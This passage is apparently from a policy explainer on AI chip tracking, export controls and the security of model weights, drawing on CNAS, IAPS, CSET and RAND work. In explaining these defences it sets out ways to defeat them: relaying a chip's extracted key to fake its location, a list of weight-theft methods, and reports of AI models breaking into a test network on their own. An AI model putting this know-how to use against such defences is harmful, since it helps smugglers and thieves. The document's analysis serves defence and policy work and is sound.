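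For this to work, the module has to withstand deliberate tampering by the chip's owner. Commercial security features mostly protect owners against outsiders, and their designers did not plan for a well-funded attacker with the chip in a laboratory. Aarne, Fist and Withers therefore suggest introducing protections in stages, and estimate that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to achieve adequate hardware security. Manufacturers could soon send out a basic licence as a firmware update, for exports that already carry a high risk of diversion. Tamper-evident chips, on which any interference leaves a permanent trace, would come next and would be good enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Fully tamper-proof chips, for countries where inspectors cannot go, would come last.

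CNAS presents such features as an alternative to ever wider export bans. With ordinary chips, a government worried about misuse has to refuse the sale, and often refuse sales to neighbouring countries as well. American companies then lose revenue, and foreign customers look for suppliers that use no American parts. With an operating licence, the government could permit a sale and withdraw permission later. CNAS proposes that the Commerce Department give companies that build in these features easier access to foreign markets, possibly including lower-risk customers in China. The same hardware could let a developer prove the size of a training run without revealing its data, which would make international agreements easier to verify.

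A RAND working paper from the same year, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, also looks for features that would justify exempting chips from export controls. One of its mechanisms, offline licensing, resembles CNAS's operating licence. The other, the "fixed set", would let a chip form fast connections only with a predetermined group of other chips, to stop buyers from combining small purchases into a large training cluster. Fixed sets need no key renewals and give nobody the power to shut down a customer's chips. But running a finished model takes far fewer connected chips than training one, so a buyer with many small sets could still serve a model to many users.

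In December 2024, Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri published another CNAS paper, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, which focuses on smuggling. For that purpose, a chip has to be able to prove its location but does not have to be able to shut itself down.

Proposals differ on whether these features would ever make sales to China safe. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would trade market access for security only in allied and neutral countries, because owners in China or Russia could circumvent the protections. BIS included a version of this trade in the AI Diffusion Rule, which made one kind of trusted status for data-centre companies conditional on being able to verify that chips had stayed in the approved country. BIS abandoned the rule before this condition could be tested.

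### Measuring distance by signal delay

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommends verifying a chip's location by timing a signal instead of using GPS. GPS signals do not get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

A server in a known place sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that identifies it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds means that

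distance ≤ 200 × *t* ÷ 2 km

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,000 km away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in China, since even the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away. Signals can travel up to 50% faster by radio, so a cautious regulator would assume a speed of 300 km per millisecond. This raises the limit to 1,500 km, which still rules out China.

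An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply to a ping, but cannot make the signal arrive sooner than physics allows. A fast reply to a nearby server can therefore confirm an honest owner's claim about where the chip is. A slow reply is only grounds for suspicion, because the chip might be in Shenzhen or in Singapore behind a congested network.

The servers also have to be close enough to the chips to rule out a location in China. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there could confirm that a chip was outside China only if the chip replied within about 1.5 milliseconds. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles, a figure it attributes to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). That corresponds to a round trip of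 a third of a millisecond and is more than enough to distinguish Malaysia from China.

The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key. A smuggler could then put the key in a cheap computer near the server, which would respond promptly while the real chip ran in China. Location verification depends on some of the same hardware security as an operating licence. But a smuggler gains less by defeating it, because a chip that doesn't need a licence works whether or not it responds to the server.

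### What tracking would cost and achieve

IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is more cautious and describes the cost of a system that would also include physical inspections as "feasible but non-trivial".

Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen judged methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they were. They favour pings from a central system, followed by physical inspections where the pings suggest a problem. They rate pings as more robust than video inspections, inventory software, and the mail-in inspections that Fist and Grunewald suggested in 2023. Pings also cost less than physical inspections and become relatively cheaper as the number of chips grows.

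Under the proposal, one body would be responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after several resales. Otherwise the duty to report a missing chip could fall on whoever had diverted it. To avoid conflicts of interest, an independent organisation certified by BIS would run the servers. Each company could choose its own method at first, and BIS could impose the best one after a trial period.

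CSET concludes that location verification would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that it has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. With six officers covering half of Asia, BIS will be able to follow up few of those leads. Grunewald and Fist had supported the White House's request to raise BIS's budget from $191 million to $313 million, and an increase like that seems necessary for any tracking system to be useful.

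### The Chip Security Act

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act with bipartisan support in May 2025. The bill would have required advanced AI chips to carry "chip security mechanisms" before export and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip, "to the maximum extent practicable". The department can choose among data centre inspections, company attestations and pings.

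These options provide very different levels of assurance. An attestation is only the owner's word, and a smuggler would lie. Inspections are better, but Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the text requires only "periodic" ones, and an owner who knows the date can prepare for it. That would remove the surprise that the CNAS sampling scheme depends on. The law's effect therefore depends largely on what the department chooses, and a department under pressure from industry could comply while requiring very little.

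In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the bill and two others on chip exports to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objection. The bills gained momentum in November after reports that Huang had had a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Lawmakers and advocates told The Straits Times that the news made legislation more likely (*Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access*, 2026).

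The last obstacle in the negotiations was Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), he agreed on 3 December to include all three bills. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text, and the bill was not yet law.

One of the accompanying bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. Aarne, Fist and Withers had hoped that security features would let the government relax its bans. Congress is now close to both requiring tracking and widening the ban, so chipmakers would pay for the features without getting looser bans in return.

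### Feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the interview.

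Foster has an interest in the bill, but Nvidia's conduct soon supported his account. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software estimates a chip's location from signal delay and other data, and already covers more than 100,000 chips (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Megaspeed alone imported more chips than that. Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement. It would also be checking its own customers, a conflict of interest that CSET wanted to prevent by using an independent operator.

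This shows that tracking is possible when the customer cooperates. The association can fairly call it "untested" against determined smugglers.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises a different objection, that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for a Chinese one. This is correct. Pings would have confirmed that Megaspeed's chips were in Southeast Asia while Alibaba used them. Location verification addresses only smuggling, so regulating chip rental requires the customer checks in BIS's November 2026 rule.

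### Backdoors and trust abroad

Nvidia's main public objection is that hackers would find and exploit kill switches and backdoors. In August 2025 the company wrote that its chips "do not and should not have" them, as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that it rules out such features. The Center for AI Safety quotes a clause saying the act may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A ping lets the server estimate a chip's distance and reveals nothing about the customer's work. Nvidia's objection is therefore weak as applied to this bill.

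The objection is much stronger against the operating licence, which lets someone other than the owner stop the chip. This is true even though the licence would be openly documented and Aarne, Fist and Withers say their design needs no secret monitoring or insecure backdoor. An attacker who disrupted the licensing system could eventually disable data centres around the world, and a foreign government would have to trust the US government not to do the same in a dispute. The clause in the act therefore protects customers but also rules out the one mechanism that would make a smuggled chip useless.

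Foreign customers may not draw such fine distinctions, and some could choose another supplier rather than accept any American tracking. Nvidia has little left to lose in China. Faisal reports that the company has told investors to expect no revenue there, although sales of less advanced chips brought in $2.4 billion in the latest quarter. The commercial risk is mainly in Southeast Asia, the Gulf and other places where buyers can choose between suppliers. Applying the same requirement to all American chipmakers would at least stop them from losing customers to one another.

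### Old chips and Chinese chips

Tracking will help least with chips that have already been smuggled. Nvidia can offer a firmware update for existing chips, but nobody running a smuggled chip has a reason to install it. The hardened module in the CNAS design would block outdated firmware, but only on chips that have yet to be made. Tracking would become more useful as new chips replaced old ones. Chips improve so quickly that the untracked ones would lose much of their importance within several years, though they could still run AI models in the meantime.

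American controls also do not apply to chips that China makes for itself. The Center for AI Safety responds that Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips a year, while China's estimated annual demand for a single Nvidia model, the H20, is 1.8 million. Grunewald and Fist found that developers had used Chinese chips for only two of 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025. Beijing is working to close the gap that both figures show.

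CSIS cites allegations that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Tracking features in Nvidia's products could not have prevented this, because Huawei had designed the chips itself.

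## Protecting model weights from theft

Limits on chips and cloud rental make a frontier model hard to build, but someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a training cost of nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that period cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief could also remove the safety training, and no company could close the thief's account. A shortage of chips would still limit how many copies the thief could run at once.

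Someone leaked the weights of a leading Meta model in 2023, and in January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that a model close to GPT-4 had leaked. The AI Diffusion Rule's licence requirement for weights would not have prevented either leak, because it applied to companies that knowingly export models.

### How RAND assessed the threat

Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts for the RAND study. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and the others came from government, the security industry, independent AI research and the study of insider threats. The authors compiled 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories:

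- running unauthorised code
- using stolen or guessed credentials
- undermining the system that controls access
- bypassing that system, for example through a less secure copy
- attacks specific to AI, such as imitating a model from its answers
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical access to the machines
- attacks through suppliers
- bribing, extorting or planting staff

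RAND's "Securing AI Model Weights" includes an attack if a real case was found, if several experts vouched for secret cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought the attack likely to become practical. Some of the tools are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

The experts then rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack on an ordinary technology company with basic security would be for five classes of attacker. RAND generally placed a defence at the lowest level where the attack it counters scored above 1. Eight of the attacks scored 1 for everyone except state-level attackers.

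The scores are a rough consensus, and the experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states. RAND thinks it may have underestimated the threat, because most operations by the strongest states never become public.

### The five security levels

Each security level (SL) should stop one class of attacker and includes the measures of the levels below it. The resources in the table are upper limits for a single operation.

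| Level | Attacker | Resources | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | A few central copies that staff cannot read directly, background checks |
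| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

The higher levels also require independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 needs two such layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight.

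RAND listed eight urgent measures and judged that a company could complete most of them within about a year if it made them a priority, but it did not say when companies could reach each level. Several of these measures, such as insider threat programmes and restricted interfaces to the weights, belong to SL3. SL4 may require companies to change how they set up data centres. RAND doubted that a standard cloud service could meet SL4, which would limit how far cloud companies can protect their customers' models.

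RAND defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations". In 2024 it considered SL5 "currently not possible". Developing defences against the most capable states might take five years, and companies would probably need help from the national security community.

### Slowing down the copying

Weights have one advantage for the defender, which is their size. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and stores each in one byte, or eight bits. The time needed to copy it out depends on the speed of the connection:

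- Data to copy: 10¹² × 8 = 8 × 10¹² bits
- At 1 gigabit per second: 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours
- At 1 megabit per second: 8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 93 days

At the higher speed, a thief could finish overnight. At the lower speed, the security team has three months to notice.

RAND therefore favours limits on outgoing data. At SL3, a researcher might be allowed to send out 1 gigabyte a month, so copying the example model would take one person 83 years. RAND suggests allowing 50 such accounts, and an attacker who controlled all of them would need 20 months. At SL4, the limit applies to every connection and is built into the hardware, for instance by using cables that carry little data, so even an attacker who had taken over every computer inside could not raise it.

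RAND suggests an SL4 limit of perhaps 5 percent of the weights' size per year. For the example model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13 kilobits per second, so a full copy would take 20 years. But a thief may not need a full copy. Models often work well with only four bits per weight, and a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Together, these reductions would shorten the theft to two and a half years. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the whole.

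Such a limit makes it hard to serve customers. Thirteen kilobits per second is roughly 260 words of plain text per second, far too little for a popular chatbot running on that copy. Strict limits therefore seem to suit models a company uses internally much better than models it sells. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

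### Current security and the plans for SL5

Companies do not usually announce their security level. In *Security*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were well behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that works with these companies, but this was a personal estimate from May 2025, and developers may have improved since.

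In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo criticised AI companies' security commitments. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had committed to no specific security measures for models that raised the risk of biological or chemical terrorism. Nevo blamed market incentives, because a company bears only part of the harm when someone steals or tampers with its model, and falls behind its competitors if it alone spends heavily on security.

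Nevo proposes a US government programme covering hardware, software, staff, buildings and shared services such as counterintelligence. Government agencies would first build small pilot data centres that only run models, then full-scale ones costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, much as it does the national laboratories. Every three months, the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems by attacking them. Nevo wants the United States to have the option of SL5 without having to use it for every model.

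*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft of the technical requirements, describes a network with no outside connections. The computers that handle the weights sit in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building. These computers run only approved, cryptographically signed code, and hardware limits the data they can send out. The draft is intended mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research, whose most valuable models might be used mostly in-house.

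The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, says the team is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers.

Today's AI chips lack some of the necessary protections, and manufacturers need years to add them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a separate processor to keep their memory private. Companies might have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted disks, which could rule out training one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

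### Can anyone keep out a determined state?

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed on whether SL5 is attainable. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. This is hard to settle by experiment because a successful theft might stay secret for years.

AI is making skilled attackers less scarce. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest network without human help in every run they completed, though AISI had not planted a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. As recently as April, the notable result was a model's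 first success against a small, weakly defended network.

The test was easier than a real theft because the models' cyber safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network. But RAND classifies attackers by their people, time and money, and an attacker with a model that can do this work needs less of each. A company at SL2 could therefore face attacks that RAND expected only from a crime syndicate.

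Strong defences still appear to help. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the older of the two models could threaten real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Irregular has an interest in the value of good security, because it is a security company and its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's study.

Imperfect security is still worth paying for because it can keep out criminals, most insiders and less capable states, and it forces the most capable states to spend more and risk discovery. But it is not enough for a policy that would fail if a single copy of the weights were stolen. RAND did not cover planning for such a theft in its study, though it called such planning important.

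### Stolen ideas

A rival can also steal the methods behind a model. Better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues. Limits on outgoing data do little to protect such methods, because an engineer can explain some of them in a short conversation. Thiergart mentions a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design.

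Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways to steal ideas. Most come from the 2024 study, but six are new, including looking over someone's shoulder and getting staff to reveal secrets in conversation. The experts worried most about people. Some attacks, such as exploiting misconfigured systems or the knowledge of former employees, seemed feasible even for amateurs.

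The study proposes five levels of protection for ideas, which companies would add to their protection for weights. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice, such as telling only the relevant team about sensitive research. The third adds formal secrecy labels and separate compartments for different projects. At the fourth level, companies would review what staff publish and restrict staff's foreign travel. At the fifth, staff could not work on the protected ideas remotely and might live on site.

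Weights are still worth protecting even if ideas leak, because anyone who can run stolen weights can use them immediately, while using a stolen training method requires chips, data and engineers. Chip controls therefore still help against someone who steals ideas, although better methods let the thief do more with the same chips. But an idea can improve every later model, so over several years losing it could harm a company more than losing one set of weights.

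### Imitation and open models

Any paying customer can collect a model's answers and use them for distillation, so a competitor may not need to break in. RAND includes this in its list of 38 attacks. Its SL3 measures include limiting how many questions each account can ask and looking for suspicious patterns across accounts, since an imitator can open many. SL4 adds small random changes to the answers.

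These measures slow imitators down, but a company that sells access to a model must still give customers the model's answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list distillation from reasoning models among the methods behind the Chinese company DeepSeek's success. This shows how useful distillation is, but not that DeepSeek copied a competitor, because developers also distil their own models. Outsiders cannot imitate a model they have no access to, so a company can protect an unreleased model far better than one on sale.

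Some developers also publish their weights for anyone to download, and RAND sees no value in protecting particular copies of such a model. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. If that gap persists, even perfect security at the leading companies would delay the spread of a given capability by only months.

Thiergart replies that security would matter even if China caught up, because close rivals have more reason to sabotage each other. A company using AI to speed up its own research might never recover from a well-timed attack. This is a good argument for protecting data centres from sabotage, but it leaves the objection about scarcity unanswered. The case for preventing theft, like the case for compute controls, depends on what defenders do with the months they gain.

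### The costs of secrecy

The strictest measures would change how AI researchers work. Some of RAND's experts wanted only the low tens of people to have access to the weights, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. Many popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings need full access to the weights, so they do not meet RAND's SL3 requirements. Thiergart warns that government security clearances take too long for the AI industry, that many technical staff are not US citizens, and that dividing research into compartments, as governments usually do, would reduce productivity too much.

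Much of the burden of protecting weights depends on where companies draw the security boundaries. Under the draft SL5 standard, most research could take place on the wider isolated network, outside the weight enclaves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would also let a company guard its weights closely while sharing its ideas more freely. They take no position on which ideas to keep secret, since wider sharing can be valuable for science and useful applications.

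Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check what a company is building. RAND's SL4 measures bar third parties from the weights and from the machines that hold them. An independent auditor could still query the model through a restricted interface, but could not examine its inner workings without the company's help. The draft SL5 standard provides for such examinations inside the enclaves, so vetted auditors could do them there if companies or regulators added an exception to the access rules.
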